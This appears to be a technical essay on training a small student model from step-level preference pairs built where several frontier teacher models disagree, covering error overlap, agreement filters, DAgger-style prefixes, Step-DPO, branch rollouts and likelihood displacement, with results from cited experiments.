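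The score is much less informative when many answers are good. In summarization, models wrote different summaries even when all of them were acceptable. The gain was also small on grade-school arithmetic with written reasoning, which Hamidieh and colleagues attribute to the variety of valid answers and styles. Step-level training may have the same problem, because there are usually several sensible ways to continue a solution.

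In a simulated environment, a program can determine whether two steps are both valid. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) computes the set of correct next actions for an agent, which are the first actions of all the shortest plans that the available information supports. Two teachers that choose different actions from this set are both right. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) points out that agreement with a single reference action gives only a lower bound on the quality of a step.

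Most tasks have no such simulator, but scoring the answers separately can help. Yagubyan's judges also rated each answer alone on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, even though the same judges usually picked a winner when forced to choose. Nearly equal scores suggest that the choice of winner means little. A single rating had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so this test also needs repeated calls to the judge.

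Differences in wording are easy to remove from tool calls and equations, which a program can put into a standard form, but harder to remove from prose. They can make token-level comparisons misleading. *DiffGate* (2026) compared one teacher with its student on mathematics and found that their token probabilities differed by almost the same amount in correct and incorrect solutions. The largest differences often fell on ordinary words or variable names. Two teachers with different styles would raise the same problem.

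A developer can test for ambiguity by clarifying the instructions and checking whether the teachers agree more. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political-science studies and had 13 language models do the same. The models disagreed far more on texts that the three researchers also disagreed about. For one task, the researchers then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models also agreed more with them. Two 7B models did worse with the longer instructions, so the test needs capable teachers.

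Clearer instructions don't help if the information is missing. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats this as a separate cause of disagreement, which it calls impossibility. For an agent, it might mean that two teachers are guessing at the contents of a file neither has seen. The best next step may then be to open the file, which neither teacher proposed.

### How often is the better teacher right?

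Once developers have ruled out the other causes of a disagreement, they still have to decide which teacher to believe. The simplest case is verdicts, where each teacher labels a step right or wrong. Suppose one teacher's verdicts are correct 90% of the time and the other's 80%, and their errors are independent. Only the better teacher is correct on $0.9 \times 0.2 = 18\%$ of steps, and only the weaker one on $0.1 \times 0.8 = 8\%$. They therefore disagree on 26% of steps, and the better teacher is correct on $18/26 = 69\%$ of those. Always siding with the better teacher would mislabel 31% of the disputed steps, even though that teacher is wrong on only 10% of all steps.

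Accuracies this far apart are realistic. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 95.6% of the time, while GPT-5.4, with its built-in reasoning switched off, did so 81.2% of the time. The models compared whole answers, and newer models may do better.

A third teacher with 80% accuracy helps. If its errors are also independent, the three split on 42% of steps, and the majority is correct on 84% of those, compared with 77% for the best teacher alone. On these split steps, the majority is correct 90% of the time when it includes the best teacher, but only 64% of the time when the two weaker ones outvote it. A developer who knows the accuracies could, for example, send only the steps where the best teacher is outvoted to a more expensive check.

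All of this changes if the teachers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the first two teachers are still 90% and 80% accurate, but both are wrong on 8% of steps instead of 2%.

| Share of steps | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 72% | 78% |
| Only the better teacher correct | 18% | 12% |
| Only the weaker teacher correct | 8% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
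| Disagreement | 26% | 14% |
| Better teacher correct when they disagree | 69% | 86% |
| Wrong verdicts among those they agree on | 2.7% | 9.3% |

Everything the developer can see has improved. There are fewer disputes, and siding with the better teacher settles more of them correctly. But the shared errors have quadrupled, and no comparison of the two teachers can find them. With independent errors, disagreement exposes eight of every ten mistakes by the better teacher. With overlapping errors, it exposes two. (A later section covers how much the errors of real models overlap.)

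The developer can't tell from the disagreement rate which column applies, because real models show rates close to both. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), gpt-oss-120B and Claude Opus 4.8 judged pairs of written drafts and disagreed on 22% of the pairs where both had a preference. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of models gave conflicting safety labels to between 10% and 20% of samples. To estimate the overlap, the developer needs a sample of steps with known answers.

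When teachers propose steps instead of judging them, they can disagree even when both are right, because several next steps may be valid. If the same independent teachers choose different valid steps in a quarter of the cases where both are right, that adds 18 percentage points of disagreement. If they also always make different mistakes when both are wrong, the total is 46%. Disagreements between a right step and a wrong one account for only 26 of those 46 points, so a system that turned every disagreement into a preference pair would get more than 40% of its pairs from cases where neither step is clearly better.

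### Disagreement as a sign of where to look

Choosing data by disagreement is a much older idea than language models. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) traces it to query by committee, which Seung and colleagues proposed in 1992. In this method, several models learn from the same labeled examples but end up somewhat different. They then vote on unlabeled examples, and a person labels the ones they disagree on most. A label on a disputed example always counts against some of the models, while a label that confirms a unanimous answer rules none of them out.

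Disagreement between models is different from one model being unsure. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, illustrate this with colored coins. If the models estimate that a red coin lands heads with a probability of 55% or 60%, each of them is quite unsure about the next toss, but they all predict heads. If their estimates for a blue coin are 45% and 55%, they predict different sides, and more data on blue coins would settle which prediction is better. To measure this, the method counts votes:

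$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that vote for label $c$. This is vote entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With three models, it is 0 if all agree, 0.58 if they split two to one, and 1 if each gives a different label.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, use this version with current models. On 825 utterances from tutoring sessions, the majority vote of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate as the three models disagreed more. This is direct evidence that disagreement between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google marks difficult cases, although the task was labeling text, not solving a problem step by step. Models from different companies also disagreed much more than models from the same company.

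In the main experiment, six models from six companies labeled 6,595 further utterances. Two experts labeled a selection of those the models disagreed on and explained their reasoning, and a language model used their labels and explanations to rewrite the labeling instructions. The models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time with the new instructions, compared with 57.8% with the instructions the experts had revised by hand over six months. The new procedure took each expert about three hours, though by then both knew the task well.

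He and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the instructions from the disagreements without any expert, which hardly helped. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the original instructions scored 0.536, the unaided rewrite 0.547, and the version with expert labels and reasons 0.658. The disagreements helped locate problems, but most of the improvement came from an expert who could tell which label was right.

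Query by committee has always depended on a source of labels, and the original version assumed those labels had no errors, according to *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013). The method also needs a competent committee. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) warns that models whose predictions are almost random reduce it to random selection.

In the classic committee method, the voting models represent what the learner knows so far, so their disagreements show what it still has to learn. When the committee consists of frontier teachers, disagreements show what is hard for the teachers instead. A small student may fail on many steps where all the teachers agree, and some of the disputed steps may be far beyond it. *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) addresses the second problem for a single teacher by giving more weight to disagreement at tokens where the teacher's preferred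 options are already among the student's likelier choices. A multi-teacher system could similarly start by checking what the student would do at the disputed step.

### Disagreement as a reason to discard

The opposite approach is to train only on examples where the judges agree. Some developers filter step labels for process reward models this way, and *RA-DPO* (2026), a paper on detecting sexist text, filters preference pairs by agreement among human annotators. The most informative test for language-model training is in *From Individual to Common*, where Yin and Shi (2026) built a dataset called Donkey.

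Donkey contains 10,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing, that have no single correct answer. GPT-4o answered each prompt twice, so both answers are usually good. Another model rated their average quality at 9.33 out of 10 and the gap between them at 1.20. Two reward models with about 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, chose the better answer in each pair. They agreed on 63% of the pairs, while random choices would give 50%. On older datasets with more obvious differences in quality, reward models agree on 80% to 90% of pairs.

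Yin and Shi trained the student, Gemma-2-2B, with SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model and averages the log-probability over the tokens in each answer. The table gives the student's win rates in percent on two chat benchmarks.

| Pairs and labels | Number of pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.69 | 47.5 | 42.60 |
| Both judges agree | 6,300 | 52.21 | 59.5 | 55.86 |
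| Skywork only, equal size | about 6,000 | 47.15 | 57.1 | 52.13 |
| ArmoRM only, equal size | about 6,000 | 49.80 | 54.1 | 51.95 |
| Agreed pairs, plus disputed pairs with random labels | 10,000 | 51.23 | 58.0 | 54.62 |
| All pairs, Skywork's labels | 10,000 | 48.20 | 64.6 | 56.40 |
| All pairs, ArmoRM's labels | 10,000 | 49.29 | 60.0 | 54.65 |

With equal amounts of data, training on the agreed pairs beat training on either judge's labels by almost 4 points. The direction of the labels mattered, because reversing them on the agreed pairs lowered the average to 36.62, worse than before training.

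How useful the disputed pairs were depended on the judge. ArmoRM's labels for them were no better than random ones (54.65 against 54.62). Skywork's labels beat random ones by 1.8 points, and the student trained on all of Skywork's labels had the highest average in the table. Yin and Shi conclude that the individual preferences contain some real information but much less than the shared ones. Their results support this for Skywork but not for ArmoRM.

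Skywork's lead over the agreed pairs is also fragile, so the comparison at equal size is stronger evidence. With Qwen2-72B as the evaluator, the lead comes entirely from Arena-Hard, where Yin and Shi used a win rate that doesn't correct for length. That could favor the Skywork student, whose answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 15% longer than those of the student trained on agreed pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, which does correct for length, the agreed pairs were 4 points ahead. But with Llama 3.1 70B as the evaluator, Skywork led on AlpacaEval 2 too, by 52.80 to 51.41.

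Requiring more judges to agree lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score. It fell from 52.21 to 50.79 with three judges, which left 4,000 pairs, and to 46.70 with four, which left 3,000. The score probably fell because there was less data, rather than because the labels were worse. Skywork's labels alone gave 47.15 with 6,000 pairs and 39.88 with 2,000, so the four-judge set nearly matched a Skywork set twice its size. A developer who can generate more pairs might therefore still gain from a stricter filter.

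Donkey is a favorable case for discarding disputed pairs, because most of its disputed pairs consist of two good answers and dropping them loses little useful data. Its judges were small reward models rather than frontier models, and they compared whole answers rather than steps. In a mathematical solution or a coding task, one of two disputed steps may be plainly wrong, and discarding the pair would remove the correction that the student needs.

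In the earlier arithmetic for right-or-wrong verdicts, if the teachers' errors are independent, keeping only the verdicts on which both agree gives labels that are 97% correct but cover only 74% of the steps. If a reliable check settles every dispute, the labels are 98% correct and cover all the steps. Discarding disputed steps is a reasonable choice when no such check exists or when it costs too much. If the teachers' errors overlap, accuracy falls to 91% with discarding and 92% with checking, because neither approach detects the mistakes that both teachers make.

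A developer can use both disagreement and agreement to build preference pairs. The teachers must propose different steps, because identical steps give the developer nothing to compare. The developer can then decide whether to keep each pair based on whether judges agree about which step is better.

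## How does a disagreement at one step become a training pair?

The procedure below combines parts of several published systems. With three outside teachers, one round could run as follows:

1. The student attempts a task from start to finish.
2. A program cuts the trajectory into steps.
3. Every teacher receives the same prefix and proposes the next step.
4. The program groups proposals that have the same effect, such as the same value or the same tool call.
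5. It keeps prefixes with two or more groups and drops the rest.
6. A vote, a judge model, the teachers' past accuracy or a check of the outcome picks the winning group.
7. A step from the winning group becomes the chosen step, and a step from outside it becomes the rejected step.
8. Filters remove pairs that are likely to teach the wrong thing.
9. The student trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.
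10. The updated student attempts new tasks, which starts the next round.

Dividing a solution into steps is easy if the prompt makes the student number them. For existing text, another model can do it. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to divide long solutions into steps. During preference training, they compared steps at only four points in each of about 3,000 problems per round. With three outside teachers, even that many comparisons would take about 36,000 calls per round.

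To group tool calls, *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) converts them to a standard form, so that two calls count as the same if they use the same tool with the same arguments, even if their formatting differs. It trains on single steps, and only on those where an expert and the student disagree, but it does not use several frontier teachers.

### A worked example

A student is asked for the final price after a shop raises a price of 100 by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. The student has correctly written that the price rises to 120, so the prefix is the question plus that step.

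| Model | Next step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 20% of 120 is 24, so the price falls to 120 − 24 = 96 | 96 |
| Teacher B | The cut leaves 80% of the price, and 0.8 × 120 = 96 | 96 |
| Teacher C | The cut cancels the rise, so the price returns to 100 | 100 |
| Student | 20% of 100 is 20, so the price falls to 120 − 20 = 100 | 100 |

(A frontier model would hardly make this mistake today, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.)

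The three teachers' proposals all differ in wording, but A and B reach the same result and C reaches a different one. Because the results differ, the program keeps the prefix. A and B's result, 96, wins the vote and is also the correct answer, so A's step can be the chosen step and the student's own step the rejected one. The program never pairs A with B, because that would only teach the student to subtract instead of multiplying.

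Suppose that before training, the student was three times as likely to write the rejected step as the chosen one. In the numerical example in the first section, training moved the two log-ratios to +2 and −1, a gap of 3. The same gap would multiply the odds of the chosen step over the rejected one by $e^3 \approx 20$, making the student about 6.7 times as likely to write the chosen step.

A student trained on this pair may not have learned how percentages work. The pair fits the rule that a percentage applies to the current price, but it also fits a preference for the number 96 or for A's phrasing. The student needs pairs with other numbers and wordings to distinguish the rule from these preferences.

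### Whose prefix should the teachers continue?

The procedure starts from the student's trajectory because a teacher's trajectory would rarely contain the student's mistakes. DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 imitation learning method, uses the same idea. The student acts, and an expert labels each situation the student reaches with the right action. In the worst case, the error of plain imitation grows with the square of the number of steps, while DAgger's grows only linearly.

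Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapted the method to agents that fix software. In round $i$, each turn follows a mixture of the two models:

$$\mu_i = m_i\,\pi_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m_i)\,\pi_{\theta_i}$$

At each turn, the teacher acts with probability $m_i$ and the student acts otherwise, with $m_i$ falling towards zero over the rounds. The teacher labels every turn, whichever model acts, and the student trains on these labels with SFT. The teacher acts more often in early rounds because a weak student working alone soon gets stuck, and labels for situations it can't recover from are of little use.

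The table shows what percentage of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, each student solved. The teacher was an open 30B coding model.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3 | 29.8 |

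For the 4B student, the mixture's lead of 3.9 points over on-policy distillation is about 18 tasks, which could be chance. But the mixture also came first with the 8B student, and with both students on 100 held-out tasks from another collection. Unlike on-policy distillation, the mixture needs only text from the teacher.

A robotics experiment isolates the effect of the prefix better. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compared two sets of 26,373 teacher labels. A robot trained on labels for situations the teacher had reached succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes, compared with 87.8% for one trained on labels for situations the student had reached. Using four times as many labels for the teacher's situations raised success only to 78.8%.

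Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, objects that asking the expert for one action at every step produces no complete expert trajectory that a test could check, and requires the expert to process the history afresh each time. He instead lets the expert take over partway and finish the task. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the teacher continues for only a few steps. On question answering with a search tool, the gains leveled off after two or three. A preference pair needs only one step from each teacher, so longer continuations are mainly useful for checking where a step leads.

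DAgger also produces data that could be used for preference pairs. Whenever the student acts, DAgger records the student's action and the teacher's label for the same prefix. Li and colleagues train only on the label, but the action and the label could form a pair if they have different effects.

Training pairs can also be built from the expert's prefixes alone. Chen and Yuille sample the student's next action at each of these prefixes and train the student to prefer the expert's action. Their 9B student solved 41.4% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, compared with 21.7% for plain SFT and 23.8% for SFT with the same rewritten training examples. They acknowledge that the method can't cover situations created by the student's mistakes, so it works best when the expert's trajectories already contain the important decisions.

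### Picking the winning step

The table compares four ways to pick the winner.

| Method | Needs | Result in the price example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Three or more teachers | 96, by two to one | Most teachers may share a mistake |
| Judge model | Further calls, with the steps in both orders | 96, if the judge does the arithmetic | The judge may favor a style or its own family |
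| Past accuracy | Records of each teacher on similar steps | The most accurate teacher's answer | Repeats that teacher's mistakes |
| Checked outcome | A known answer or a test | 96 | Many tasks have neither, and a bad step can still end well |

Each teacher's vote can be weighted by its past accuracy. If the teachers' errors are independent and each gives a right-or-wrong verdict, the best weight for a teacher with accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A teacher with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 80% gets 1.39, so two of the weaker teachers outvote the stronger one by 2.77 to 2.20.

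Agreement between teachers can be stronger evidence when they propose steps than when they give verdicts. There are many possible wrong numbers, so two teachers that make unrelated mistakes seldom arrive at the same one. Agreement is weaker evidence when one wrong answer is especially tempting, as 100 is in the price example.

Checking the outcome is best where possible, since it doesn't depend on the teachers' opinions (the next section explains how). If both steps lead to success, the developer can prefer the more efficient route. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) also ranks continuations of the same history by outcome and then by efficiency.

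### Step-DPO and the wording of the chosen step

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) applies DPO to single reasoning steps. Most wrong solutions begin correctly, so rejecting a whole solution also penalizes its correct steps. Step-DPO rejects only the first wrong step. It uses the DPO loss from the first section, with the question and the correct steps before the mistake as the prefix.

To build a pair, Lai and colleagues had the student solve a problem with a known answer. If the student failed, GPT-4 or a person located the first wrong step, which became the rejected step. The student then made several new attempts, each continuing from the steps before the error. The first new step of an attempt that reached the right answer became the chosen step.

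About 10,000 such pairs raised a 72B student from 61.7% to 64.7% on the 5,000 test problems of the MATH benchmark. Trained on 5,000 pairs, the student reached 64.1% with Step-DPO and 62.5% with DPO on whole answers. A 7B student that started at 54.8% reached 55.8% with Step-DPO and 55.0% with DPO on whole answers. These models are far behind current ones and the gains are modest, but step-level pairs did better at both sizes.

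Lai and colleagues also compared corrected steps written by GPT-4 with ones written by the student, which matters more for outside teachers. The 7B student reached 55.1% with GPT-4's corrections and 55.8% with its own. The difference is 35 problems, so it needs confirmation. They attribute it to the low probability the student assigns to GPT-4's text, which makes that text hard to learn from.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measured this problem in web agents. The teacher finds the first mistake in a failed attempt and rewrites the student's responses from there. The student assigned much lower probability to the teacher's text than to its own, mostly because of the reasoning. The corrected actions accounted for only a few percent of the training loss, so ordinary SFT would mostly train the student to imitate the teacher's wording.

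Ishmam and Marino show the teacher examples of the student's writing and ask for corrections in that style. They also give more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected action more likely, and keep the rest of the reasoning close to what the student would have written. Students trained this way scored about 5.5 to 10.7 points higher than those trained with other methods.

A system with several teachers could avoid much of the problem by using the teachers only to decide which group wins. The developer would then sample the student repeatedly from the same prefix and use one of the student's own steps from the winning group. If the student reaches 96 in 10% of attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will reach it. If none does, the developer can use a teacher's step in the student's style instead.

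Later methods are not limited to the first mistake. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains on rewards for every step in a solution, and *GPO* (2025) focuses on critical steps. GPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven scores in its comparison, by 1 to 7 points.

*GPO* also connects step-level DPO to reinforcement learning. A step's advantage $A$ is how much it raises the expected reward above the average for its prefix. If the reference model wrote both steps and the one with the higher advantage is always chosen, step-level DPO has the same solution as imitating the reference model's steps, each weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$. For example, if the average chance of success is 50% and $\beta = 0.5$, a step that raises it to 75% gets a weight of 1.65, and one that lowers it to 25% gets 0.61. This result doesn't cover steps written by outside teachers, because it assumes the reference model wrote both steps.

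### Should the rejected step come from a teacher or the student?

In the price example, teacher C and the student both reach 100, so either step could be the rejected one, but the student would not write them equally often. If it would write C's exact sentence once in a million attempts, reducing that to once in ten million widens the log-ratio gap by 2.3, which lowers the loss but hardly changes what the student does. If it writes its own wrong step 30% of the time, the same tenfold reduction lowers that rate to 3%.

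Training against C's sentence may still make the student less likely to reach 100 in other ways, since the two steps share an idea, but it corrects the student less directly. Chen and Yuille therefore sample four actions from the student, drop any that match the expert's, and of the rest, reject the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. Two to four samples worked better than one, and more than four added little.

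If the student already agrees with the winning group, it has no mistake of its own to reject. A pair made from two teachers' steps can then only reinforce a choice the student would have made anyway, so the prefix is a good candidate for skipping. The opposite case, in which all the teachers agree on 96 and the student writes 100, is more valuable. Counting the student's step as another proposal in the grouping would keep such prefixes. (The next section covers experiments that compare sources of rejected steps.)

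### Near-ties

Two steps with different effects can still be almost equally good. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an update raises the probability of a response if its true chance of winning is higher than the current student implies. If two steps were exactly tied, many independent labels would therefore cancel out. But a dataset usually has only one label for each pair, and DPO trains on that label as if it were certain.

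*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the data imply that one response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows, so nothing in the pair itself limits how far the student widens the gap.

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum margin. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) has a language model score each response and keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5. Xiong and colleagues estimate the chance of reaching the right answer after each step and require the logarithms of the two chances to differ by more than 0.4, so the better step must be at least about 1.5 times as likely to lead to the right answer.

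A margin is only as reliable as the estimates used to compute it. Xiong and colleagues use eight continuations per prefix and a weighting scheme meant to reduce noise. If a developer simply counted successes in eight continuations, two steps that each succeed half the time would pass this filter about 49% of the time. Using more continuations, or repeating the comparison with new continuations, would remove many of these chance differences.

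Another remedy is to train on the size of the difference. Nath and colleagues describe an existing loss of this type, which in the notation of the first section is

$$\Big(\Delta r - \beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the scores a reward model gives the two responses. If $\Delta r$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the target gap is 1, and the student has no reason to go further. The method they propose also learns from reward differences, but keeps a separate term for the preference labels. Both approaches depend on good scores, so they don't help a developer who has only the teachers' votes.

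### Differences in length

The log-probability of a step is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small changes add up. If every token in a 200-token step becomes 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 2. The same rise in a 10-token step requires every token to become about 22% more likely. Long steps can therefore dominate training just because they contain more tokens.

Chen and Yuille compensate by dividing $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's length. The divisor is 4 when the longer action has 16 tokens and 20 when it has 400. SimPO, the loss that Yin and Shi used, averages over tokens instead.

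Neither correction helps if the chosen steps are usually longer. A teacher that writes at length and often wins will teach the student to write at length. Developers can check whether chosen and rejected steps have similar lengths on average, and cut explanations that don't affect the result. They can also vary the format. Chen and Yuille show each pair of actions in several equivalent forms, always with both actions in the same form. Their 2B student scored 85.5% on altered versions of a tool-use test with this variation and 76.6% without it.

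### When the chosen step becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall even while the chosen step becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Training another model the same way to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely. The effect can also make a model less safe, as when training one to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

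The risk is greatest when the two responses look similar to the student. Razin and colleagues measure this with

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \|h^+\|^2$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are sums of the student's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score means greater similarity and more risk. The developer runs the student, so this works even if the teachers return only text. In their refusal experiment, removing the pairs with high scores prevented the damage better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

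Lowering the probability of a wrong step can also lower the probability of the right one. Step-level pairs are especially prone to this because the two steps can share most of their symbols, as "120 − 24 = 96" and "120 − 20 = 100" do. Such pairs are also the most useful, because they isolate the mistake, but a similarity filter could easily remove them. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* drops pairs whose word sequences overlap by more than 95%. That filter would discard two 25-word steps that differed only in one number, since they would overlap by 96%. For steps, it makes more sense to apply such a filter only when the results also match.

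For similar steps with different results, an added SFT term seems the better remedy. It rewards the student directly for writing the chosen step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Chen and Yuille use $\lambda = 0.5$. Without this term, their 2B student's tool-use accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.5%, and a 4B student's fell from 76.5% to 62.5%. Smaug, a method summarized in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), also adds a term that keeps likelihoods high when the two responses differ by only a few edits. No experiment has compared filtering against an SFT term on step-level pairs from several teachers.

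Developers can detect the problem early by tracking the probability of each chosen step. In the main experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in the next three. A developer could inspect or drop those pairs after one pass. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that likelihoods also fell on test data, so developers may also want to track some pairs that the student doesn't train on.

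### Starting the next round

Once the student reliably writes 96, training on a pair that rejects 100 improves it little. Xiong and colleagues therefore collect new pairs from the updated student in every round. They also make the updated student the new reference model, which resets the penalty for moving away from the reference to zero. This lets the student change more over several rounds, but small unwanted changes can also accumulate. Chen and Yuille collect new rejected actions each round but keep the original reference model.

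The best number of rounds depends on the student. In Chen and Yuille's experiments, the 9B student peaked after one round, while the 2B student needed several and then began to overfit. Developers should therefore test the student on held-out tasks after every round and stop when it no longer improves.

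## How can one check which teacher was right?

The most direct check is to continue the solution from each proposed step until a program can verify the result, such as by comparing it with a known answer or running tests. In the price example, the disputed step was the last one, so comparing 96 and 100 with the known answer settled the dispute. Most disputed steps come earlier, so a model has to finish the solution before the result can be checked.

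In a branch rollout, the developer returns to the disputed prefix, inserts teacher A's step, lets a model continue to the end and checks the outcome. The developer then repeats this with teacher B's step. If solutions usually succeed after A's step and fail after B's, A's step was probably better, even if nobody can say what was wrong with B's. For an agent, the developer also has to restore the files and the rest of the environment to their state before the disputed step.

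### Who should finish the branch?

A teacher makes fewer mistakes than the student when finishing a solution, but a strong teacher can also recover from a bad step, and then the outcome reveals little about that step. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much the outcome depends on which model finishes the solution. They took 40 failed solutions by a 1.7B student to 10 mathematics problems that a 4B teacher had solved in all four attempts. At about 5,900 points where the two models preferred different next tokens, they inserted text from the teacher and let the student continue. As a control, the student tried again from the same points without help and succeeded about 10% of the time.

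| Text written by the teacher | Gain over the student's own retry, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.41 |
| 16 tokens | 3.25 |
| 128 tokens | 16.51 |
| Everything up to the answer | 79.68 |

When the teacher wrote the rest, roughly nine in ten attempts succeeded, although all of them continued a solution that had originally failed. A disputed step would nearly always pass such a test, whether it was good or bad. If the student finishes instead, a success also suggests that the student can make use of the step. (A step is much longer than a token, so the gain of 1.41 points doesn't predict what a whole corrected step would add.)

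The student isn't always the best model to finish a solution when checking a step, though. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) measures a step by its advantage, which is how much it raises the finishing model's chance of success. If that model succeeds from almost anywhere, or almost nowhere, the advantage is close to 0 for good and bad steps alike. A weak student's attempts to finish very hard tasks therefore can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

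One remedy is to give the student several attempts and count the branch as a success if any of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose the student succeeds 50% of the time after a good step and 20% after a bad one. The gap is 30 percentage points with one attempt and 39 with two, but only 3 with sixteen, because even the bad step then nearly always leads to a success. Setlur and colleagues found that a few attempts worked better than one, as long as $K$ was not too large.

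### How much does one branch prove?

Simple retries succeed 10% of the time, so an alternative step can pass by luck. If a developer tries five alternatives that are no better than the student's own step, each with a 10% chance of passing, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes.

Suppose that a quarter of the alternatives raise the student's chance of success to 60% and the rest leave it at 10%. Then 67% of the alternatives that pass one branch rollout are real improvements. If the developer requires an alternative to pass two rollouts out of two, the share rises to 92%. Running branches from the student's own step also helps, because it shows how often a retry alone would have worked.

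A failed branch can also be misleading, because the student may make another mistake later. Li, Hou and colleagues also tested repeatedly replacing the student's tokens as it wrote, using 200 randomly chosen problems. The student solved 28.4% of the problems alone, 36.1% with about 23 random replacements per solution, and 74.5% with about 408, close to the teacher's 76.9%. The gains grew with the number of corrections, so testing corrections one at a time will reject some that help only together with others.

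Some branches fail only because they reach the length limit before giving an answer. In *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the student starts a solution, the teacher continues it and the student finishes it. When the teacher took over after 2,048 tokens instead of 512, the trained student's score on hard Minesweeper puzzles fell from 19.25% to 12.50%. Later takeovers also caused more solutions to reach the length limit. A developer should record branches that reach the limit as unfinished, not as evidence against the disputed step.

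### Critical Step Optimization

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, used branch rollouts to build preference pairs. Their student was CK-Pro-8B, an agent that searches the web, handles files and writes code. Their method, Critical Step Optimization (CSO), has a frontier teacher and trains on single steps, but it has only one teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so disagreement between teachers plays no part. One round works as follows:

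1. The student attempts tasks with known answers, and CSO keeps the failed trajectories.
2. At each step of a failed trajectory, Claude proposes five alternative actions.
3. Claude also scores the student's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. Its scoring rubric gives 35% of the weight to correct code and 25% to relevance.
4. The step becomes a candidate if the student's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
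5. For each alternative above 0.65, the student continues from that action to the end of the task.
6. If the final answer is right, the alternative becomes the chosen step and the student's original action the rejected one.
7. The student trains on these pairs with DPO, using $\beta = 0.5$.

Li, Zeng and colleagues ran up to two rounds in the main experiment. They tested the student on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 100 search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

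| Training | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond SFT | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-level DPO without outcome checks | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| Step-level DPO with rewards estimated from outcomes | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |

CSO's lead over step-level DPO without outcome checks can't come from better step scoring, because both methods used the same scoring model. The student trained with CSO answered about 11 more GAIA questions correctly than the one trained with DPO, and 14 more than the original student. The results come from three runs, but all on the same questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Claude scored 62.1% on GAIA, well above the trained student.

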